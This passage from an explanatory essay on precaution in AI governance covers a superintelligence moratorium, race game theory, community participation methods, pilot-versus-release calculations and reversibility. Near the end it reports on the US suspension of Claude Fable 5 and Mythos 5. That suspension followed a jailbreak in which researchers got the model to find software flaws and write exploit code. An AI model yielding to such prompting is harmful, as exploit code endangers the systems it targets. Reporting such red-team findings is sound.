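The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues say that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 10²⁶ calculations to train today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the limit on training would no longer prevent its development.

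A country might still cheat. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. They would respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and then escalate. They admit it is hard to predict how well this would work.

Critics also fear that governments would abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That danger is also serious, but it doesn't make the monitoring safe. Taleb and colleagues warn that new interventions against ruin can create systemic risks of their own, and prefer to remove the dangerous activity instead. A moratorium removes an activity, but it needs a large new inspection system to do so.

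*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that stopping can be in a state's own interest if it expects to lose more from uncontrolled superintelligence than it would gain from supremacy. If the argument is right, the usual objection that each competing state gains by continuing, even if all would be better off stopping, does not always hold.

A simplified example shows when. Suppose that supremacy is worth 100 to a state, that losing control of superintelligence is worth −2,000 to every state, and that any race has a 10% chance of ending in that loss of control. If both states race, they are equally likely to win. The table gives the expected result for one state.

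| | Its rival stops | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 0 | −200 |
| It races | −110 | −155 |

A state whose leaders see a serious risk of losing control of AI does better by stopping if its rival stops, but by racing if its rival races. Verification therefore matters even between selfish states, because each will stop only if it trusts the other to stop. But if a state's leaders put the chance of losing control at 2%, racing is better for them whatever the rival does. A moratorium therefore needs leaders to take the danger seriously, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough.

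They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The Future of Life Institute also supports partial steps. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's policy director called in September 2026 for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing but said the urgency required practical solutions.

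### What a halt would cost

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* objects that a pause would make long-term stagnation more likely. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing AI and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. This would preserve some of the benefits of AI, but not those that require a much more capable general system.

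Suppose superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year. A one-year halt would then have to reduce the chance of killing all eight billion people by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. A 20-year halt would have to reduce it by 7.5 points. Someone who thinks extinction almost certain would easily accept the 20-year halt, while someone who puts the risk at 2% would refuse it. The figures leave out future generations, whom both extinction and permanent stagnation would harm.

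### Knowing when to resume

The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not say how many scientists make a consensus, who would count them, or how anyone would measure public support across countries. A government could therefore choose a friendly panel if it wanted to resume development, or demand unanimity if it opposed AI.

Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for resuming, which might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. One commenter on Barak's post wants current models to have close to zero failures on safety tests before developers build more capable ones.

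These tests would be useful, but they would all take place Before. If evidence from weaker systems cannot show what a superintelligence will do, no test can fully satisfy the condition of scientific consensus. Yudkowsky and Soares would require a theory good enough to justify a first attempt, like those that designers of space probes have. Researchers could use existing models to work on one during a halt, but nobody knows how long it would take.

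Political leaders may not wait until safety is agreed. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

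## The case for giving affected communities a say, and ways to do it

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes strong public support a condition for developing superintelligence, but a majority can support a system that harms a minority. Advocates of community participation care more about whether the people a system's mistakes would harm accept it, and on what terms. Affected people include some who never use the system, such as tenants whose landlord screens applications with AI.

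The Wingspread Statement requires a process that includes potentially affected parties, and *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making* lists public participation among four common elements of the precautionary principle. Supporters of participation argue that it leads to better decisions, and that it is unfair to impose a risk on people who had no say in it. In theory, though, a government could protect people well without asking them.

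### What experts cannot settle

Suppose a city wants an AI system to screen benefit claims for fraud. The city receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. The supplier offers two settings.

| Setting | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 160 | 490 |
| Lenient | 120 | 98 |

A statistician can produce this table but can't tell from it which setting is better. The strict setting catches 40 more frauds and flags 392 more honest claims, almost ten for each extra fraud. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a late payment does and how much people mind fraud. The city must also decide how accurate the system has to be before anyone relies on it, and who bears the consequences of a mistake. It could make flagged claimants wait for their money, or pay them immediately and try to recover the money from any who were dishonest.

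Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, thinks disagreements like this are central to precaution. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he argues that precaution matters more as a process of learning and deliberation than as a rule for making decisions. He adds two conditions to Knight's risk and uncertainty. Under *ambiguity*, people disagree about how to define, measure or rank the outcomes, even when they know how likely each one is. Under *ignorance*, nobody can list all the outcomes.

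The choice between the settings is ambiguous in this sense, and more data would not resolve it. Officials who present one setting as the scientific answer hide a value judgement. Stirling warns that powerful companies and institutions are best placed to get their own judgements accepted as science. Letting other people challenge these judgements makes them explicit. This is partly why Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, called public engagement a way to be "more rigorous - as well as more democratic".

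Another reason to ask affected people is that they know things experts don't. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, gives an example from Denver, where planners thought poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents pointed out that these shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

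Experts may also be too confident that they can manage a technology's risks. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?* (Smallman, 2017) compared ten years of British public debates about new technologies with expert and policy reports. The public broadly supported the technologies but saw their risks as unpredictable and inherent. Scientists and policymakers expected that more research would make the risks quantifiable and manageable. The public's attitude seems at least as reasonable as the experts' for frontier AI.

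Stirling makes a good case that experts should not decide alone, but his argument doesn't show that affected people should decide. He cites a finding in rational choice theory, going back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, that no method can combine conflicting preferences into one definitive ranking. This undermines the idea of a single scientific answer, but it applies equally to a vote by claimants. The case for giving claimants a share of the decision rests more on fairness, because they would be harmed by mistakes and cannot easily take their claims elsewhere.

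### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American programme for poor neighbourhoods. She had seen officials use the word "participation" for almost anything, so she ranked its forms by how much power people had over the result. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Rung | What affected people can do | Example with an AI system |
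|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to someone else's plan | A developer puts patients on a panel so that it can advertise their support |
| 2. Therapy | Receive help in adjusting to it | An employer answers complaints about AI monitoring with a course on coping with change |
| 3. Informing | Learn what will happen | A company publishes a transparency report |
| 4. Consultation | Give an opinion | A developer surveys its users |
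| 5. Placation | Advise, while others decide | A company sets up an ethics board and may ignore its advice |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share the decision | A school and its parents must agree on the rules for an AI tutor |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes | Tenants have a majority on a board that can suspend a screening system |
| 8. Citizen control | Run it themselves | A language community owns and manages its own translation model |

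Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the tokenistic rungs because none of them gives people an enforceable right to influence the system. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), AI users are usually informed or consulted at best. *Lost in Translation* (2025) finds that the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia likewise informed and consulted people about AI policy but did little to share decisions with them.

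"Tokenism" is a harsh word for informing people, and Arnstein herself says informing them can be the most important first step. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that people often don't know when AI is affecting them. People who don't know a system is affecting them cannot object to it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), which is about people affected by AI they don't use, also stresses that participation relies heavily on being informed.

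A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder is also not always better. If the residents of one town controlled the release of the cyber model, they could accept its risks on behalf of hospitals everywhere else. Arnstein admits that the ladder simplifies, since neither the powerful nor the powerless is a uniform group.

### How the main methods work

The cheapest method is *open consultation*. An authority publishes a proposal with some questions, anyone can reply before a deadline, and officials read the replies before they decide. This can bring in evidence and objections, but the replies aren't binding. Organisations with paid staff find it much easier to reply than a single parent does. The answers also depend on which options people know about. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers kept asking for small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else they could have asked for,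 such as free health insurance. A consultation about which AI system to buy has the same flaw if it leaves out the option of buying none.

In *co-design*, developers work with affected people to define the problem, build a prototype and revise it after participants try it. Participants can influence what data the system uses, how it presents its results and which mistakes the developers test for. They rarely get to decide whether to build the system, because most co-design starts after that decision. Their influence may also disappear when the supplier updates the model.

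*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a *participation ledger*. The paper examines the documents of four projects that used AI in urban planning. Only one project specified how it paid participants, and none fully explained which contribution had led to which change.

Suppose residents at a planning workshop notice that an image generator keeps drawing parks without continuous wheelchair paths. The ledger would work like this:

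1. The organisers record the complaint and the terms on which the residents gave it, including consent, privacy, pay and permission to reuse it.
2. When the developers change the system in response, they link the change to the complaint.
3. They add a test, such as a fixed set of prompts and a guide for scoring the pictures, and run it before and after the change.
4. They repeat the test on each later version.
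5. If a version fails, an authorised community representative can use a *capability voucher* to request a pause until the developers have fixed the problem.

Participants could also earn credits, and perhaps money, whenever their test catches a fault again.

Mushkani has specified the ledger but not yet tried it in long-term use. It records what the developers say they changed and why, so a dishonest developer could credit residents with a change it had already planned. A voucher has force only if the organisation using the system agrees to honour it or writes it into the supplier's contract. Someone could also use the ledger to punish people who complain, so Mushkani allows pseudonyms. The repeatable test is probably the ledger's most valuable part, because it can protect people long after the workshop ends.

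Consultation and co-design mostly attract people who already care about the subject. A *citizens' assembly* avoids some of this bias by choosing members by lottery. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, they draw between 30 and 200 members who together resemble the population in characteristics such as age, gender and income. The members question experts and interested parties, then discuss the issue with a neutral facilitator. Organisers often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. Large assemblies have about 100 members and meet for around 20 days, while the smallest have about 15 and last a day or two.

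A citizens' assembly suits broad questions, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, but governments usually don't have to follow its recommendations. The people who write the question and choose the speakers can also steer the result. And because the assembly is selected to resemble the whole population, it contains few members of any small minority. If 4% of a city's residents claim a benefit, an assembly of 100 would have about four claimants.

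A *standing panel* consists only of affected people, who typically serve for a year or more. They can follow a system as it is updated and complaints come in, whereas an assembly usually disbands after making its recommendations. The panel's founding rules determine whether it can only advise or can also suspend the system. Arnstein warns against panels with a few hand-picked members who answer to nobody in their community and whom officials can easily outvote. Members may also come to think like the officials they meet every month. Fixed terms help with this, and so does letting claimants' organisations choose some of the members.

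A city may want both a panel and an assembly. Stirling thinks precaution needs affected people, who bring their own values and interests, and other citizens, who can independently check how officials have framed the problem.

The most demanding method is *collective consent*, in which a group can accept or refuse something on behalf of everyone it represents. Kyi and colleagues propose it for personal data, because individual consent fails when one person's data reveals something about others. Someone who uploads a photograph of a party, for example, cannot consent for all the guests. Under their scheme, a regulator or company would ask for consent to a particular use of data, and a neutral body would organise a *consent assembly*, whose members would accept the use, accept it on conditions or reject it. If they rejected it, the company would have to revise its proposal and submit it to another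 assembly. A new assembly would also meet whenever the technology or the law changed. Groups with special concerns could have separate assemblies, and individuals could opt out of the collective decision.

No consent assembly has met yet. Kyi and colleagues illustrate the idea with imaginary cases. In one, members refuse to let a start-up train an image generator on people's old uploads. Kyi and colleagues want at least 75% agreement, so someone has to decide in advance what happens if only 60% want to refuse. If the use goes ahead in that case, its opponents bear the burden of proof. Regulators and companies could depart from an assembly's decision if they explained why and considered holding another assembly. Unless a law makes the decision binding, it is closer to very good advice than to consent, and would count as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

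### A city decides whether to screen benefit claims

The city with the two settings could combine several of these methods. It should begin before it looks for a supplier, because refusing a system becomes expensive once it has signed a contract. It would publish the problem it wants to solve and the alternatives, including hiring more caseworkers, simplifying the forms and leaving things as they are.

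It then draws an assembly of 36 people by lottery, half of them recent claimants and half other residents. The claimants include disabled people, people who speak little English and some whose payments the city has wrongly stopped before. Approval needs 27 votes, so any ten claimants can block approval. If no version of the system gets 27 votes, the assembly has refused it.

The assembly meets for six days over three months. Paying members £150 a day costs £32,400 in total, plus travel and childcare. The city must make sure that this income doesn't reduce the claimants' benefits. The members also get £20,000 to hire a statistician and a welfare lawyer of their own choice. Arnstein describes a neighbourhood council that approved a new service centre and realised only after the opening ceremony that it had needed its own advisers to understand the legal details.

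The members might accept the system on condition that the city uses the lenient setting, keeps paying people while it checks their claims, and tries the system on old claims before it affects anyone. One claimant, whose employer gives her different hours every week, says she worries that the system will mistake her changing income for fraud. The city records her concern in a participation ledger, along with a test on 200 claims from honest people with irregular earnings. The supplier must pass this test before each update.

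Refusal has to be a real option, and it should be collective so that it doesn't single anybody out. A claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse individually, and anyone who did might look suspicious. Since 36 people chosen by lottery have no mandate to overrule an elected council, the council could promise in advance that their refusal will stop the purchase for a year unless councillors overturn it in a public, recorded vote. Either way, the council would have to answer every recommendation within 30 days and give reasons for each one it rejected.

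After the launch, a standing panel of nine claimants would see the error figures and complaints every month. The decision would reopen if the supplier replaced the model, if the system flagged more than 1% of honest claims, or if the city wanted to use it for another benefit. The panel could suspend the system in the meantime. For the new decision, the city would draw new members, as Kyi and colleagues recommend, so that nobody has to defend an earlier vote.

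### Objections

Most claimants can't judge whether a statistical model is sound, but a statistician can explain what each setting does while they consider what a wrongly stopped payment would mean. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which assemblies deliberated well on complex subjects and were hard for elites to manipulate. Deciding which errors to measure involves values as well as facts, which is a reason to let assembly members question the experts. The objection that the public can't judge technical questions is stronger for the cyber model, because its developer could not safely show the most important test results to a large group. A few members with security clearance could see them, but the public would have to trust those members.

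A lottery also doesn't make a group fully representative. People can decline the invitation, and those who have six days to spare may differ from those who don't. Eighteen claimants cannot represent every kind of claimant. The city can publish which groups it failed to recruit and seek them out separately. In the example, 98% of claims are honest and half of the assembly's members don't claim the benefit, which should ease any concern that claimants have an interest in weak checks.

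The objection about delay is stronger for some decisions than for others. Three months is little for a system the city might use for ten years, but a lot for a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind. Stirling suggests screening every case first and reserving the slower, participatory process for those where people disagree about what counts as harm. An AI system that sorts a company's own invoices would not need an assembly. A trained panel could be kept ready for urgent decisions. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, thinks language models could save time by translating and summarising discussions, though organisers have hardly begun to use them this way. He also worries about political bias, and letting a developer's model summarise a debate about that developer would be especially awkward.

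Participation takes work, which often falls on people with little time. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained about constant surveys: "my washing doesn't get done that day". Pay and childcare help, but they don't make it easier to describe again how an official mistake nearly made you lose your home. Kyi and colleagues would reduce the number of assemblies by holding one for each purpose, such as advertising, rather than one for each company. Organisers should also avoid asking people about decisions that have already been made.

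Effects that cross borders are the hardest problem. The city can let its claimants decide how it uses a system. But the cyber model might help someone in one country attack a hospital in another, and the hospital's patients have no vote where the developer is based. Local participation still works for local uses of a global model. To have a say in the release itself, people elsewhere would need either an international assembly, which no government would have to obey, or an agreement between states.

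The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is open to countries outside Europe, provides for some public involvement. Article 19, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each state to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI are duly considered through public discussion and consultation with interested parties, "as appropriate". Article 16 requires states to have measures for managing AI risks that, where appropriate, take into account the perspectives of people whose rights a system may affect. States must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

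The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, so it would apply to the benefit system. Each state can choose how to address the risks from other companies. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it had 21 signatories by September 2026, including Canada, Japan and the United States. In May, the European Union became the first party to ratify it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date for its entry into force.

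Article 19 does not specify whom a government must consult, how early, or whether it has to respond. A government could probably satisfy it with an open consultation, which is only halfway up Arnstein's ladder.

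## When a small first step is worth its cost

The dispute over caution is partly about how likely a system is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and what people lose when somebody blocks a safe system. Putting numbers on these shows which disagreements would change the decision and when a small first step is better than a large one, though it won't settle every argument.

### Two kinds of error

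Suppose a financial regulator must decide whether to allow an AI system that gives pension advice. A *false alarm*, blocking a safe system, would cost the public £10 million in lost good advice. A *missed harm*, allowing a harmful system, would cost £1,000 million in ruined pensions.

Let p be the probability that the system is harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 10, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × 1,000. The regulator should therefore block it when:

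p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed harm

If blocking a safe system would cost £10 million and missing a harm would cost £1 billion, the regulator should block the system when the odds of harm exceed 10/1,000, a probability of about 1%. If a missed harm would cost only £20 million, the threshold would be 33%. Waiting until harm is more likely than not makes sense only when both mistakes would cost the same.

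The rule can also account for Sunstein's point that caution carries risks. If people who can't use the pension system would turn to worse advice on social media, the harm of a false alarm includes their losses, and this raises the threshold.

### Red, green and amber lights

The regulator could also look for more evidence before deciding. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto analyses this choice with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a real signal from noise. The model depends on the ratio of the two expected costs:

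R = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a missed harm)

The regulator should block the system if its test result is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a safe one. If R is tiny, almost any result would lead to a block, so the regulator should block the system without waiting for a result (a red light). If R is huge, almost no result would lead to a block, so the regulator can approve the system immediately (a green light). If R is in between (an amber light), the evidence could change the decision, and the best policy is to wait and monitor.

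Kaivanto identifies the red light with weak precaution and the green light with a mild form of the innovation principle. A regulator can accept both without contradiction because they apply at different cost ratios.

The width of the amber range depends on how well the test distinguishes harmful systems from safe ones. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful systems score d points higher on average. In the table, a case is red if even a safe system would fail at least 99% of the time, and green if even a harmful one would pass at least 99% of the time.

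| Difference in average scores (d) | Red light if R is below | Green light if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless test) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 770 |

A better test widens the amber range because its result is more worth waiting for. If the test is useless, there is no amber range. People who distrust all AI safety research see every test as useless, so they will favour either a ban or no restrictions, depending on which mistake they think is worse. This could explain some of the polarisation over AI, even among people who accept that harms and benefits can be traded off.

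Suppose the pension system has a 20% chance of being harmful. R is then (0.8 × 10) / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.04, which is a red light when d is 1. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator could let a twentieth of the public use the system under supervision and stop it when harm appears. A harmful system would then cost £50 million instead of £1,000 million. Keeping a safe system out of the sandbox would still cost £10 million if the company has no other way to reach the market. R would therefore rise to 0.8, which is amber.

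The case moves into the amber range because the trial limits the cost of a mistake while preserving the chance of a much larger benefit later. Small scale alone isn't enough. If the regulator never noticed the harm, it would eventually approve the system for everyone and the cost would return to £1,000 million. R would also stay the same if the sandbox only divided both costs by 20.

This analysis works better for a pension adviser than for the cyber model. Nobody can list all the cyber model's uses, so the regulator would not know which costs to put into the formula.

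### The value of not committing yet

Waiting is useful only if it leaves the regulator free to choose later. Economists have valued this freedom in studies of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce an activity's net benefits, which generally justifies restricting it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who spare a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but they can't undo cutting it down. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

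The same reasoning applies to a bank that wants an AI agent to make payments for its customers. A safe agent would be worth £20 million over the coming year. If the agent has a hidden flaw, criminals will find it and do £150 million of damage. The bank estimates a 10% chance of such a flaw. Releasing the agent to everyone therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × £20 million − 0.1 × £150 million, or £3 million. Because this is positive, a bank that considers only expected value will release the agent.

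Now suppose the bank could find out immediately and for free whether the agent is flawed. It would release a safe agent and cancel a flawed one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0, or £18 million. The option value is £18 million minus £3 million, or £15 million.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = E[max(outcomes)] − max(E[outcomes])

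In words, it is the expected value of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, minus the expected value of the best choice made beforehand. It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the same choice. Fisher stresses that it does not depend on disliking risk. But it is the value of information to someone who has not yet committed, so it disappears once the bank takes an irreversible step.

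Gathering information takes time and money. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the ignorance, and that delay can itself cause damage. For example, the climate continues to warm while governments wait for better climate science.

The option value may also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD cites research by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary uncertainty about the forests' value. A bank that isn't sure whether a flaw would cost £50 million or £500 million should probably work on that estimate first.

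### When expected learning justifies more caution

A common argument for restricting AI is that researchers will understand it better in a few years. This is a good reason to avoid a step that can't be undone. But the argument can fail for the many deployments that are matters of degree, where exposure builds up over time.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that use a possibly toxic product over two periods. The damage depends on how much they use in total. Both start with the same beliefs about the danger, but only one expects new scientific evidence before the second period. The paper examines whether that society should use less of the product in the first period.

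Suppose two countries are deciding how many hours pupils should spend with AI tutors, which might gradually harm their concentration. Only one has commissioned a study, which will report in five years. Because that country can adjust to the results, it expects to be better off later and has less reason to worry now. But its future use of the tutors also depends on what the study finds. That makes its future less certain, and a prudent country prepares for uncertainty by cutting back early.

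People's preferences determine which effect is stronger. Let v(c) be the benefit people get from consuming an amount c. Their *absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Their *absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save to guard against future risks. Gollier and colleagues prove that expecting to learn more justifies greater caution now only if P is larger than 2A.

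The condition is simpler in the standard case where v′(c) = c^(−γ) and γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion. Here A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so P is larger than 2A only if γ is below 1. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their income for life. Someone with a lower γ would accept the toss, and someone with a higher γ would refuse.

Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so it would be easy to misjudge whether most people's γ is above or below 1.

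People who would refuse the coin toss have a γ above 1, and the prospect of a good study gives them a reason to use the tutors more in the meantime.

In one of the paper's simulations, with γ at 0.5, the prospect of better evidence cuts first-period use from 10 to 4. Use falls below 2 if society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. When γ is 1, better evidence makes no difference unless that limit on removal applies. When γ is 2, learning and irreversibility have opposite effects on first-period use. The condition on P is not always sufficient, but it guarantees more caution for a common family of preferences, or for risks that are small or have only two possible levels.

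The result undermines only the claim that expecting to know more later is always an extra reason to hold back now. It doesn't justify ignoring the danger in the country with the study, and both countries may still have good reasons to limit the tutors.

It also assumes that evidence arrives regardless of how much people use the product. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the case where regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Learning this way generally favours adopting AI faster, so that harms come to light sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the research, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to assess before companies use it.

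Gans makes a good case for starting early, since some evidence can come only from use, but a small start may provide much of that evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about the risks over time, it is best to adopt a technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption.

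### A pilot at a tenth of the scale

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company's choice between deploying AI, running a pilot and waiting. Waiting keeps the company flexible but teaches it nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot provides that knowledge at a limited cost, but it has value only because it changes what the company can do when it decides later. If managers have already decided to go ahead whatever the pilot shows, they don't need to pay for one.

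Suppose the bank gives its payment agent to a tenth of its customers for six months, and then to everyone for the rest of the year. A safe agent earns £1 million during the pilot and £10 million afterwards. The damage from a flaw depends on how many customers are exposed, not on how long they are exposed, so a flaw costs £15 million if the bank catches it during the pilot and £150 million if it doesn't.

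If the bank catches 80% of flaws, a flawed agent costs £42 million on average (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 150). The pilot is then worth £5.7 million (0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 42).

| Option | Result if safe (90%) | Average result if flawed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release | +20 | −150 | +3.0 |
| Pilot, 80% detection, no false alarms | +11 | −42 | +5.7 |
| Pilot, 80% detection, 10% false alarms | +10 | −42 | +4.8 |
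| Pilot whose harm cannot be undone, no false alarms | +11 | −150 | −5.1 |

*All amounts are in millions of pounds.*

Compared with full release, the pilot gives up £9 million if the agent is safe, an expected loss of £8.1 million. It saves £135 million each time the bank catches a flaw, so the expected saving is £13.5 million multiplied by the detection rate. The pilot therefore beats full release only if the bank catches more than 60% of flaws. If the bank catches less than about 38%, the pilot is worse than not releasing the agent at all.

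False alarms matter less in this example. If the bank wrongly cancels one safe agent in ten after the pilot, the expected value falls to £4.8 million, which is still better than full release. The advantage disappears only if the false alarm rate reaches 30%.

Irreversible harm is much more serious. Suppose the flaw lets criminals use the pilot to copy every customer's records, including those of customers outside it. The bank can switch off the agent but can't get the records back, so the flaw costs £150 million whether or not anyone notices it. The pilot then delays the benefits without reducing the damage, and the expected value is −£5.1 million.

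Making the pilot smaller would not solve this, and it would help little in the reversible case. With a hundredth of the customers and the same 80% detection rate, the expected value rises only from £5.7 million to about £6.0 million. If the smaller pilot lowered the detection rate to 78%, that gain would disappear. A small first step is worth its cost only if the bank can detect harm and then stop or undo it. Whether real monitoring catches 60% of serious flaws is an empirical question.

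### What the calculation cannot settle

The bank's 10% is a guess, and other guesses lead to different decisions. The next table is based on the same 80% detection rate and an assumption of no false alarms.

| Probability of a flaw | Full release | Pilot | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +11.5 | +8.4 | Full release |
| 10% | +3.0 | +5.7 | Pilot |
| 15% | −5.5 | +3.1 | Pilot |
| 25% | −22.5 | −2.3 | No release |

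The pilot is the best choice if the probability of a flaw is between about 8% and 21%, which is the bank's amber range. This range shrinks as detection gets worse. At 60% detection, it runs from 10% to about 14%. Below 50% detection, the pilot is not the best choice at any probability.

The bank therefore needs to know only which range the probability falls in, not its exact value. Its records of past fraud may be good enough for that. The company with the cyber model has no comparable record. Reasonable people could place its model in any of the three ranges, and the formula can't be used to settle their disagreement.

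The size of the loss raises a similar problem. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw and an 80% chance of detecting it, the pilot is the best option when the full damage would be between about £113 million and £354 million. Above that range, the bank should not release the agent. If the possible damage is unlimited, so is the pilot's expected cost, because even a flaw that the bank catches does a tenth of the full damage. Blocking a system may also carry unlimited risks, and treating ruin as infinitely bad runs into the same difficulty. The calculation only works if releasing and blocking both have finite costs, and people who refuse to trade some value for any amount of money will not accept that premise.

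Finally, the expected value adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose the bank receives all the profit but pays for only a third of the damage. Full release is then worth £13 million to the bank and the pilot only £8.5 million, although the pilot is worth more when everyone's gains and losses are counted. The bank would prefer the pilot only if it had to pay for more than three quarters of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that companies adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to society.

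Making the bank pay for everything would correct its incentives, but the customers in the pilot would still bear a risk mainly for the benefit of the other nine tenths of customers. The bank could pay them for taking part or let them refuse, but an expected value of £5.7 million gives it no reason to do either.

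## Whether an AI deployment can be undone

The bank's pilot was better than a full release only if the bank could undo the harm it found. It might have four things to undo. Suppose the bank discovers that criminals have used a flaw in its payment agent to steal money. It can restore the previous *software* in minutes, which engineers call a *rollback*. The agent's *actions* are harder to undo, because the criminals have already moved the money. If the bank had published the model behind the agent, the *capability* would have spread to people it could not trace. And if it had dismissed the staff who used to handle payments, its *dependence* on the agent would make switching it off almost as harmful as leaving it on.

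| What needs undoing | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Restore an earlier version or switch the system off | Little, if the earlier version still works |
| Actions | Cancel, correct or compensate | Injuries, leaked secrets, lost time |
| Spread of the capability | Delete every copy | Copies that nobody can find |
| Dependence | Rebuild the alternative and retrain people | Work that nobody can do in the meantime |

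A rollback deals only with the software, and can itself go wrong. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders to the stock market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No AI was involved, but an AI agent that trades or pays bills could fail in the same way.

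### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

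*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes what was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The government used export controls. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these had previously applied to chips and other hardware rather than to specific AI models.

The directive came after Amazon researchers reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that the administration was reportedly also alarmed about Chinese access to Mythos.

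Anthropic complied but objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It said the jailbreak was narrow, revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

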